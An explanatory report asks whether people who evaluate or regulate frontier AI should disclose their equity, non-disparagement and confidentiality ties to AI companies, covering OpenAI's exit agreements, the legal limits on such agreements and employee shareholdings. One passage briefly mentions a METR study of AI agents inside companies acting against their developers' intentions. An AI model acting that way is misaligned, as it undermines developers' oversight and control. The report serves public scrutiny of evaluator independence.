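# Should People Who Evaluate or Regulate Frontier AI Disclose Their Contractual Ties to AI Companies?

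## Who tests and regulates frontier AI, and what a conflict of interest is

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Outside these companies, a fairly small number of people test the models, review the companies' safety claims, or write and apply the rules. Many of them used to work for the companies they now judge. Some still hold shares, some have promised not to criticise a former employer, and those who see unreleased models commonly agree to keep part of what they learn secret. Each of these is a tie, meaning a past or present relationship with an AI company that could affect what a person concludes or says about it. People in medicine have argued for decades about whether doctors should have to declare their ties to drug companies, and to whom. Most of the concepts useful for asking the same question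 about AI come from that debate.

### The people

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose as confirming the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or adding evidence to them. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked OpenAI who did this work, the company named the US and UK government institutes and three private organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These testers received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR greater access, which covered their most capable internal models and the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier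 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' intentions.

Embedded evaluators are third-party evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. In a September 12, 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and argued for embedded evaluators at each company, who could confirm that the slowdown was real. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that this proposal relies heavily on a field that has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

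The US government tests frontier AI through a small division of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its job is to develop tests for advanced AI and support standards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covered its director's resignation that July. Its budget is $10 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing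 agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials to the White House.

There is little distinction between government testers and political advisers, at least in Washington. In this report, "policy staff" means officials and advisers who write, apply or advise on rules for AI, including the staff of government testing institutes. Some of the most influential policy staff do no testing. In June 2026, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as in effect a licensing regime that could spread to other companies.

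### Why so many of them come from the companies

Few people have the skills to test frontier AI, and most of them learned by working at the frontier companies, because few other places train models of that size. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. If that is right, a team with no former insiders would be very hard to put together.

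Even evaluators who have never drawn a salary from an AI company acquire a tie to one through the access their work requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. To find out, an evaluator needs non-public material, which the company normally provides under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see.

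The evidence that people move back and forth comes from individual named cases, though a headcount would be better. In September 2026, Joe Benton and Josh Engels were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made Devin Kim, a former leader of xAI, its president. It also set up a security institute and hired Jeremy Pelter, a former acting US Commerce Secretary, as its chief operating officer, so people move out of government too.

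A past job at an AI company can now count against a candidate for a government post. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then dropped Burns within days. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that this was because the White House discovered Burns had worked for Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, which doesn't strictly contradict MeriTalk's account.

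All this matters more because most people can't check an evaluator's verdict. Users, insurers, investors and legislators are affected by frontier models but, as Brundage and colleagues stress, have little ability to scrutinise them. They have to rely on somebody else's assessment, and an outside evaluator is meant to give them one that doesn't come from the company.

### What a conflict of interest is

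The usual starting point is a definition by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest* (Steinbrook, 2004) presents this definition alongside one for medical journals that covers reviewers, editors and the author's institution as well as the author. The wider definition matters for AI because an evaluator may have no personal financial stake in a company while their employer depends on a contract with it.

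In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, built on Thompson's work. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* replaces Thompson's "tends to" with "risk", defining a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on judgement or actions. Such a conflict has three parts.

The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role. For a model evaluator, that is presumably to give a true account of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and for a regulator, to make rules that serve the public. The secondary interest is anything else the person might want. Money is the obvious example, but the Academies also list professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Most of these goals are legitimate. A secondary interest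 has undue influence when it gets more weight in a decision than it should and so distorts the pursuit of the primary interest. How much weight is too much is a matter of judgement and context. The Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

Most policies cover only money because, according to the Academies, it is more objective and easier to count, so rules about it are easier to apply fairly. The Academies add that companies exert influence mainly through money, since a drug company cannot award prestigious scientific prizes. This second argument applies poorly to AI. A frontier company controls early access to models that nobody else can see. Evaluators need this access for their work and reputation, and the company can grant or refuse it without paying anyone.

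A conflict of interest is a risk that exists whether or not the person gives in to it. Bias is an actual distortion of a judgement or report in one direction, and misconduct is a choice to break the rules of the job. Suppose an evaluator owns shares in a company and tests whether its new model helps people carry out cyberattacks. She has a conflict of interest before she runs any tests, even if her report turns out to be entirely correct. If she keeps scoring ambiguous runs as harmless when a neutral colleague would not, the report is biased, though she may not realise it. Deleting the worst runs would be misconduct.

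On this last step, the Academies write that once a gift or a shareholding has actually distorted a judgement, the matter becomes a different kind of offence, such as malpractice or scientific misconduct, which calls for different procedures. But they also hold that influence can be unconscious, and unconscious bias is hard to describe as an offence. Keeping the three apart avoids this problem. It also makes the term less insulting, since a finding that a conflict exists is a judgement about the situation and not the person in it.

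People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money sway them. That may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it, because motives are hard to establish and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. A better reply is "judge my results, not my finances." The Academies answer that people who depend on a professional decision often can't assess it, that those who can may manage it only after the harm has happened, and that many decisions are close calls on which a reader has to trust the person's good faith. The reply is strongest when the model and the test are public, because a sceptic can rerun the evaluation and the evaluator's shares hardly matter. Readers can't do that when the model is unreleased and tested under contract, so they have only the report to go on.

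Some conflicts are much worse than others, and the Academies give two sets of questions for ranking them. The likelihood of undue influence depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness of the possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Frontier AI evaluation scores high on several of these factors, most clearly discretion. Reporting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated what happened in the runs. METR deserves credit for publishing that warning, which also shows how much room an evaluator has to bias the result.

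For the same reason, the Academies dislike the phrase "perceived conflict of interest". It suggests that a conflict is "real" only if somebody has already misbehaved, and it allows complaints about any connection that looks odd to an uninformed observer. They would rather have a policy specify, based on past experience, which circumstances count as conflicts.

### How a tie does its work

Three contractual ties are common among people who have worked for or with frontier AI companies. Vested equity is company shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true statements based on public facts. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal specified non-public information.

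Equity, non-disparagement agreements and confidentiality agreements can all be called conflicts of interest, but they have different effects. Equity gives its owner a reason to reach or report a favourable conclusion, because the owner gains if the company does well. A non-disparagement agreement may keep someone who judges the company accurately from voicing criticism, which makes the public record more favourable than the opinions of those who know. Under a confidentiality agreement, an evaluator may be free to state a conclusion but not to publish the evidence for it. METR did its GPT-5.6 Sol work under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR discloses this at the top of the post, so readers know about the review but not what, if anything, was removed.

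A contract can both give someone a motive and limit what they say, as when a person fears losing money or access for speaking out. The distinction still helps, because a motive should make readers ask whether to believe a statement, while a limit on speech should make them ask what the person left out. Reading the statement closely won't answer the second question.

The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties collide and either could plausibly come first. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but must also protect the person the patient might infect. An evaluator who learns of a security hole in an unreleased model is in a similar position, because publishing the details could help attackers. The same NDA may also stop the evaluator from disclosing an embarrassing test result, but that is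 probably not a conflict of obligation, because protecting the company from embarrassment is a poor candidate for a primary interest.

### Disclosure, and what it leaves in place

Disclosure means telling someone about a tie, and its effect depends on who is told. An ethics officer can keep the information private and act on it, for instance by ordering an official off a case. A client, such as a ministry that commissions an evaluation, can hire somebody else. Readers of a report can adjust how far they trust it. Public disclosure, in a register for example, lets journalists and rivals compare declarations across many reports and notice what is missing, but it reduces the person's privacy the most. For this reason, the Academies accept that disclosure outside the institution can be limited to the minimum personal detail that the policy needs.

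These forms of disclosure are not interchangeable. An official may have told an ethics office everything and the public nothing, so saying "she disclosed it" would be true of the ethics office but would mislead readers about what the public was told. In the Burns case, if the Post's account is right, the problem was what the White House knew before the appointment, and disclosure in a later test report would not have solved it.

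None of these forms of disclosure changes the tie. A declared share is worth as much as an undeclared one. The Academies call disclosure usually necessary but insufficient, and the measures that do remove or contain a tie have their own names:

- Recusal means staying out of a particular decision or evaluation because of a conflict of interest. The tie remains, but it has nothing to act on.
- Divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest. It ends the financial motive and leaves everything else.
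- Release is a company's written cancellation of a promise that someone made to it. It is the direct remedy for a non-disparagement agreement, and can loosen a confidentiality agreement.

A remedy achieves little if it doesn't fit the conflict of interest. An evaluator who has promised not to criticise a company can't speak freely about it just because she sells her shares. Recusal doesn't give readers access to evidence covered by an NDA, and it may make things worse if the person who steps aside is the one who had seen that evidence. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, along with cooling-off periods (in effect, temporary recusal) for people moving between industry and audit roles in either direction.

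In a small field, recusal can also leave decisions to less informed people, because most of those who understand a system may have worked on it or alongside those who did. The Academies allow exceptions for this reason in medicine. A scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery may take part in an early trial if the trial needs that scientist's knowledge and the institution has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

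### Two cases that test the definitions

Suppose a researcher leaves a frontier AI company, sells all her shares and joins an outside evaluator. She has signed nothing that restricts her. But she spent six years at the company, still thinks of it as the one that takes safety seriously, and is now evaluating a model built by old friends. She could truthfully leave a form about financial interests blank. Yet she may well still have a conflict of interest under the Academies' definition, because favours to friends and colleagues count as secondary interests and a long, close relationship raises the risk. Divestment can't reduce that risk any further, but recusal would help, and so would declaring where she worked and when.

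Evaluators can also develop this kind of loyalty without ever having worked for the company. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded evaluators get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and almost become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

Even under this definition, a secondary interest can look the same from outside as an expert's opinion, and the expert herself may not be able to tell them apart. The researcher may think well of her old employer because she watched it behave well. That is an opinion based on evidence, and having opinions is part of her job. A wish to spare her friends a bad report, however, is a secondary interest. A rule can't sensibly require people to declare their affections, but it can require them to disclose their dates of employment, which are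 a crude proxy that anyone can verify.

The second researcher left after a bitter quarrel over a promotion, owns no shares and would enjoy seeing the company embarrassed. Spite is not on the Academies' list of secondary interests, but the list is open-ended and a wish for revenge fits the definition. The risk here is that the findings will be too harsh rather than too lenient. A declaration limited to shares and payments would again be blank, and this time it might do harm, because readers tend to assume that a critic with no money at stake is neutral.

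A person can criticize an AI company without having a grievance against it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. That removes one motive for praising Anthropic, but it is not evidence of a grudge, and leaving a company on principle is not the kind of grievance that creates a conflict of interest.

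Even a real grudge is only a limited reason to doubt a specific claim. Someone who fell out with a company over a safety test may be angry, but they may also be the only outsider who knows how the test went, so the sensible response is to ask for the test records.

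## Agreements not to criticise a former employer

Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Some went on to test AI models or advise governments on them. Declaring this tie would have broken the contract, so asking evaluators and officials to volunteer their ties would probably not have revealed it.

### The OpenAI exit agreement

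The journalist Kelsey Piper first reported on OpenAI's agreement in Vox on May 17, 2024, after seeing the papers that the company gave to departing staff. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's report that signers could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that they would violate the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

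Companies commonly offer severance pay in exchange for a promise like this. OpenAI offered departing employees only what they had already earned. The termination letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven. One person asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he would be excluded from future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees had to wait for it to organise a sale, so exclusion would have left him with shares that he couldn't sell and that weren't worth much.

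*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the wording. Signers agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also accepted liability, with no upper limit, for all damages the company might suffer from a breach. In principle, a critical blog post could cost its writer more than the equity had ever been worth.

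Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He was prepared to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and his refusal helped make the agreement public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Piper then published leaked company documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, and these gave OpenAI sweeping power to cancel people's shares. He could have signed such long documents without reading them.

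OpenAI backed down on May 23, when it sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). It also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that the people with mutual agreements included OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

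In its release messages, OpenAI told some recipients that it was releasing them from any non-disparagement provision, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The second assurance is weaker because the company could later decide to enforce it.

### A list of people who might be bound

The canaries post appeared within about a week of the memo. It used an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. The first version counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. Those it named included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its UK counterpart, and Charlotte Stix, head of governance at the evaluator Apollo Research.

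The list was based on where people had worked, because nobody outside OpenAI could see who had signed the agreement. Several names were soon removed. Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Chris Painter of METR both said they had never signed, and the writers later replaced their count with "a variety" of former employees. Having worked at OpenAI was therefore only a rough guide to whether someone had signed.

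To get better information, the post borrowed an idea from internet companies called a "warrant canary", named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The US government can order a telecommunications provider to hand over customer data and forbid it to mention the order. Some companies therefore posted a sentence on their websites saying they had never received such an order. If one arrived, they could delete the sentence, and an attentive reader would infer that they had received an order.

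The LessWrong version requires less of people bound by these agreements. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI say so in public, which makes the silence of the others more informative without anyone having to break a contract. One commenter doubted that the legal theory carries over, since a private contract, unlike the US government, might be able to require someone to say something false. But the commenter also thought that OpenAI would fail if it sued a person for not volunteering a lie.

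The bigger difficulty is that the canary reveals little unless many people take part. Suppose that 250 of 500 former employees are bound by an agreement not to criticise the company and 250 are free. If 200 of the free ones say so, 83% of the remaining 300 are bound, so silence is a strong hint that someone is bound. If only five say so, 51% of the remaining 495 are bound, which is hardly more than the 50% a reader would have guessed without the canary.

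Participation was low, but Piper said in the discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released most people and that most of them simply hadn't posted about it. Leaving aside mutual agreements, everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the release email, and earlier leavers could get a release by writing to the human resources department. One former employee kept quiet for a different reason. The email cancelled the ban on criticism but not the clause that kept the agreement secret, so this person thought that saying "OpenAI released me" might itself be a breach, and waited until the company gave permission. If a release leaves the secrecy clause in place, outsiders may be unable to tell who has been released.

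### Whether the promise changed anything

METR tests OpenAI's models, and Beth Barnes, who then headed its research, had signed an agreement with a clause against criticising OpenAI, her former employer. According to a comment that appears to be hers, she had assumed that the clause couldn't cover true and reasonable criticism, and lawyers later told her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. In 2023 she sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. OpenAI had since emailed to say it would release her, but she wasn't sure the email had legal force, because the contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

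Barnes did not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought that having signed the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Since evaluators depend on that reputation, such a clause may deter them from criticising a former employer even if no court would enforce it.

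She also thought that other pressures were stronger. She listed confidentiality agreements first, because they already cover anything a person saw inside a company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. Her second was the companies' informal power, such as being less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Her third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

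Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, used that last point to object to the post. He argued that people who lead policy or evaluation work already have good reason not to disparage individual companies, because it would make them look partisan. He would have been surprised if the agreement had constrained anyone's official duties. Hilton also thought the post misread a separate clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships, which he took to be about poaching clients and staff. The writers had read it as covering anything that might make the company less valuable, which would include a good deal of regulation. They added his objection to the post and said they weren't confident he was wrong.

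Hilton disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had until recently been bound by such an agreement himself. He moderated his view later in the discussion, calling the agreements highly inappropriate and saying they did more damage when the signer was more prominent. Another commenter thought it unfair to accuse any individual of a serious breach of trust without clear evidence that the promise had affected what they decided or said.

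That evidence would be hard to get. One person replied that outsiders can't tell someone who is bound by an agreement from someone who has no complaints. Another said that an official may rightly avoid strong opinions about a company for years and then find something that has to be said, when a hidden reason to stay quiet would matter a great deal. Hilton is probably right about routine work, since a technical report that gives a model a bad score is not obviously "calculated to harm" anybody's reputation, although one commenter worried that an evaluation especially critical of OpenAI might count. But the public most needs evaluators to be free to speak in exceptional cases, when they find something that has to be said.

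### What a reader can infer from silence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader loses by not knowing whether an evaluator is bound by an agreement not to criticise. Of 1,000 evaluations, 300 concern a model with a serious problem, so a reader who knows nothing else puts the chance of a serious problem at 30%. An evaluator who is free to criticise the model does so 80% of the time if it has a serious problem and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

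If every evaluator is free, 240 of the 300 serious problems lead to a public warning and 60 don't. Of the 700 sound models, 70 attract a mistaken warning and 630 don't. That makes 690 silent evaluators, 60 of them with a serious problem to report, so silence lowers the chance of a problem from 30% to about 9%. In Bayes' formula, with S for silence:

P(problem | S) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

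If every evaluator is bound and keeps the promise, all 1,000 are silent whatever they found, and the chance stays at 30%.

Now suppose half of the evaluators are bound, and the reader can't tell which half. All 500 bound evaluators are silent, and 150 of them know of a serious problem. Of the 500 free evaluators, 345 are silent, and 30 of those know of one. So 180 of the 845 silent evaluators know of a serious problem, and the chance that any given silent evaluator does is about 21%.

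| What the reader knows about a silent evaluator | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Free to criticise | about 9% |
| Equally likely to be free or bound | about 21% |
| Bound | 30% |

The 21% is an average that is wrong for every individual evaluator, because the risk is 9% for those who are free to criticise and 30% for those who are bound by an agreement. Readers who have never heard of such agreements do worse, because they assume that everyone is free and put the risk at 9% even when it is 30%. OpenAI's secrecy clause encouraged this mistake.

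Disclosure can help a regulator decide which cases to test again. Suppose she can order a second test that would detect any serious problem. Without disclosure, she has no reason to choose one of the 845 silent cases over another. If evaluators disclose their agreements, she can start with the 500 cases whose evaluators are bound and find 150 problems, one for every 3.3 tests. Testing the other 345 would find only 30, one for every 11.5 tests, so she might reasonably skip them. She still has to pay for the tests, because disclosure doesn't tell her what any bound evaluator knows.

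This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that free evaluators usually speak out. If Barnes and Hilton are right, many of them keep quiet for other reasons. If we lower the 80% to 30% and the 10% to 5%, a free evaluator's silence reduces the chance of a problem only to 24%. The reader then learns much less from knowing that she is free, and an announcement that she has signed nothing could give false comfort. The example also assumes that being bound has nothing to do with whether there is a problem. A company with more to hide might press harder for signatures, in which case learning that someone is bound would itself be evidence of a problem.

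### Agreements at other companies

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since June 1. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would honour mutual agreements. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A commenter who had seen some of the agreements replied that they clearly prohibited signers from doing so.

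The promise is now part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for managing the risks of its models. Version 3.4, from July 2026, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. If the company does offer a non-disparagement clause, the signer may still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. These terms avoid the worst feature of the OpenAI agreement. But they don't rule out a clause against other criticism, such as criticism of the company's lobbying, which an official writing AI rules might well want to discuss. They also don't require signers to disclose the clause.

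In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff in London objected to a sweeping non-disparagement agreement that many had signed as a condition of getting the job, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it. One employee said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, while researchers want the old contracts changed too. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, partly credits the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori for Google's retreat on gagging former staff. An evaluator who used to work at DeepMind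 is in a similar position to the OpenAI leavers who got the weaker email, because the clause is still in the contract even though the company says it won't use it.

Companies sometimes enforce these promises. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, Meta successfully argued that the book broke a non-disparagement contract, and Wynn-Williams could not promote it, although her publisher could. She has since written that "you begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself". Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* covers her attempt to have a federal judge in California overturn the arbitration order, which Meta defends by pointing to a $780,000 payout she accepted. Meta also disputes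 the book. Her case is a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument that no AI company would ever enforce such a clause, although the memoir isn't a safety evaluation and a company might hesitate to sue a government tester.

### What the law limits

US law generally allows a company to ask former employees not to criticise it. Several laws make exceptions, most of them for reports to the authorities.

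The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the Commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Commission has also applied the rule to non-disparagement terms, fining NeuStar in 2016 over severance agreements that barred disparaging remarks to regulators. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements broke the rule. The rule protects a former employee who tells the Commission that a company misled investors about safety, but not one who tells a newspaper the same thing, and a dangerous model isn't in itself a securities violation.

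US labour law offers only limited protection against these agreements. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer can break the Act merely by offering a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause, though a later Board could overturn that ruling. The Act excludes supervisors and managers, who are among the people most likely to move into senior policy jobs. It also may not protect criticism of a model's safety, which may be unrelated to working conditions.

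California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes further. Since 2022, its Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop people from disclosing conduct at work that they reasonably believe is unlawful. Employers must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven days would roughly meet that requirement. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies from using contracts to stop staff who handle critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power over the issue.

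None of these laws clearly protects a former employee who says publicly that a company's safety testing is lawful but careless, though that may be the most useful thing an evaluator can say.

British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a legally protected whistleblowing disclosure, but disclosures to the press qualify only under strict conditions. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) reports that Wynn-Williams, in a lecture in London, called for the protection to cover existing agreements and people inside AI companies. Employees worried about a model are usually not victims of crime or harassment, so Burnham's proposal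 as announced would do little for them.

The main U.S. federal proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025 with senators from both parties. His office complained in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs deter current and former employees from going to the federal government. The bill would protect people who report AI security flaws or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double the back pay they were owed, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. This bill, too, mainly covers reports to people in authority, so it would offer little protection for an evaluator's public criticism.

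Senator Grassley's office says twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792* lists an identical House bill. In June 2026, Legisletter still showed no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

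## Shares and payments from AI companies

Former employees who are free to criticise a frontier AI company may still own shares in it, which can be worth millions of dollars. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion share options and over 1.1 billion other units of equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, this came to nearly $250 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million each, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million.

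### What people hold, and what they keep after leaving

Companies usually grant equity in stages over several years. An employee who leaves keeps the vested part and normally loses the rest, so Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning from Anthropic two months early.

A share option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Anthropic's staff options had an average purchase price of $2.91 per share, so each option was worth about $80 at the offer price. People who leave with vested options often have to use them by a deadline, which varies by contract.

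Owners of shares in a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell them. In a tender offer, investors or the company offer to buy staff shares at a set price. Fortune (2024) described one at OpenAI, where the Japanese investment group SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could sell, and nobody could sell more than $10 million. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority over former ones.

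The next sales were much bigger. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. The Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) puts the number of sellers at about 600. Around 75 reached a new limit of $30 million, and the others sold an average of $8.3 million each. OpenAI later bought about $7 billion more, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. A former employee who wants to sell before becoming an evaluator may have to wait months for a sale, and needs OpenAI to let her take part.

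Anthropic's listing makes its shares easier to sell, but a temporary ban on sales, called a lock-up, applies to insiders, former employees and consultants. As a group, they could sell up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first trading day and more on later dates over the next eleven weeks if certain conditions hold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story.

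Some people have promised their shares to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. Its seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, though Anthropic's stock market filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A person who can still cancel a donation has much the same financial interest as any other shareholder. Even when she can no longer cancel it, she may want the charity to get as much as possible. If she pledged $1 million of shares and Anthropic added $3 million, a 1% fall in the price would cost the charity $40,000.

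Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind the funder Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work. If money from that stake ever reaches groups that test AI models, their staff could have an interest in Anthropic's share price even if they own no shares.

Cash payments are simpler than shares. Once a company has paid severance, the payment gives the recipient no further stake in the company, unless the contract lets the company reclaim the money. Fees for consulting or for testing a company's model end with the contract, although the recipient may hope for another contract. Free use of models can save a testing team a lot of money and lasts until the company withdraws it, but a disclosure form about income might miss it.

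Shares held by an evaluator's spouse matter too, because they usually support the same household. They are harder to deal with than the evaluator's own shares because she can't sell them herself. If her spouse still works at the company, more may vest every few months.

At the other extreme, some stakes are so small and common that it makes little sense to treat them as conflicts of interest. Index funds and workplace pension plans could soon hold Anthropic shares (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Many savers already had an indirect stake, because Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). A rule against any financial interest in an AI company would exclude almost everyone with a pension.

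### What a damaging report would cost a shareholder

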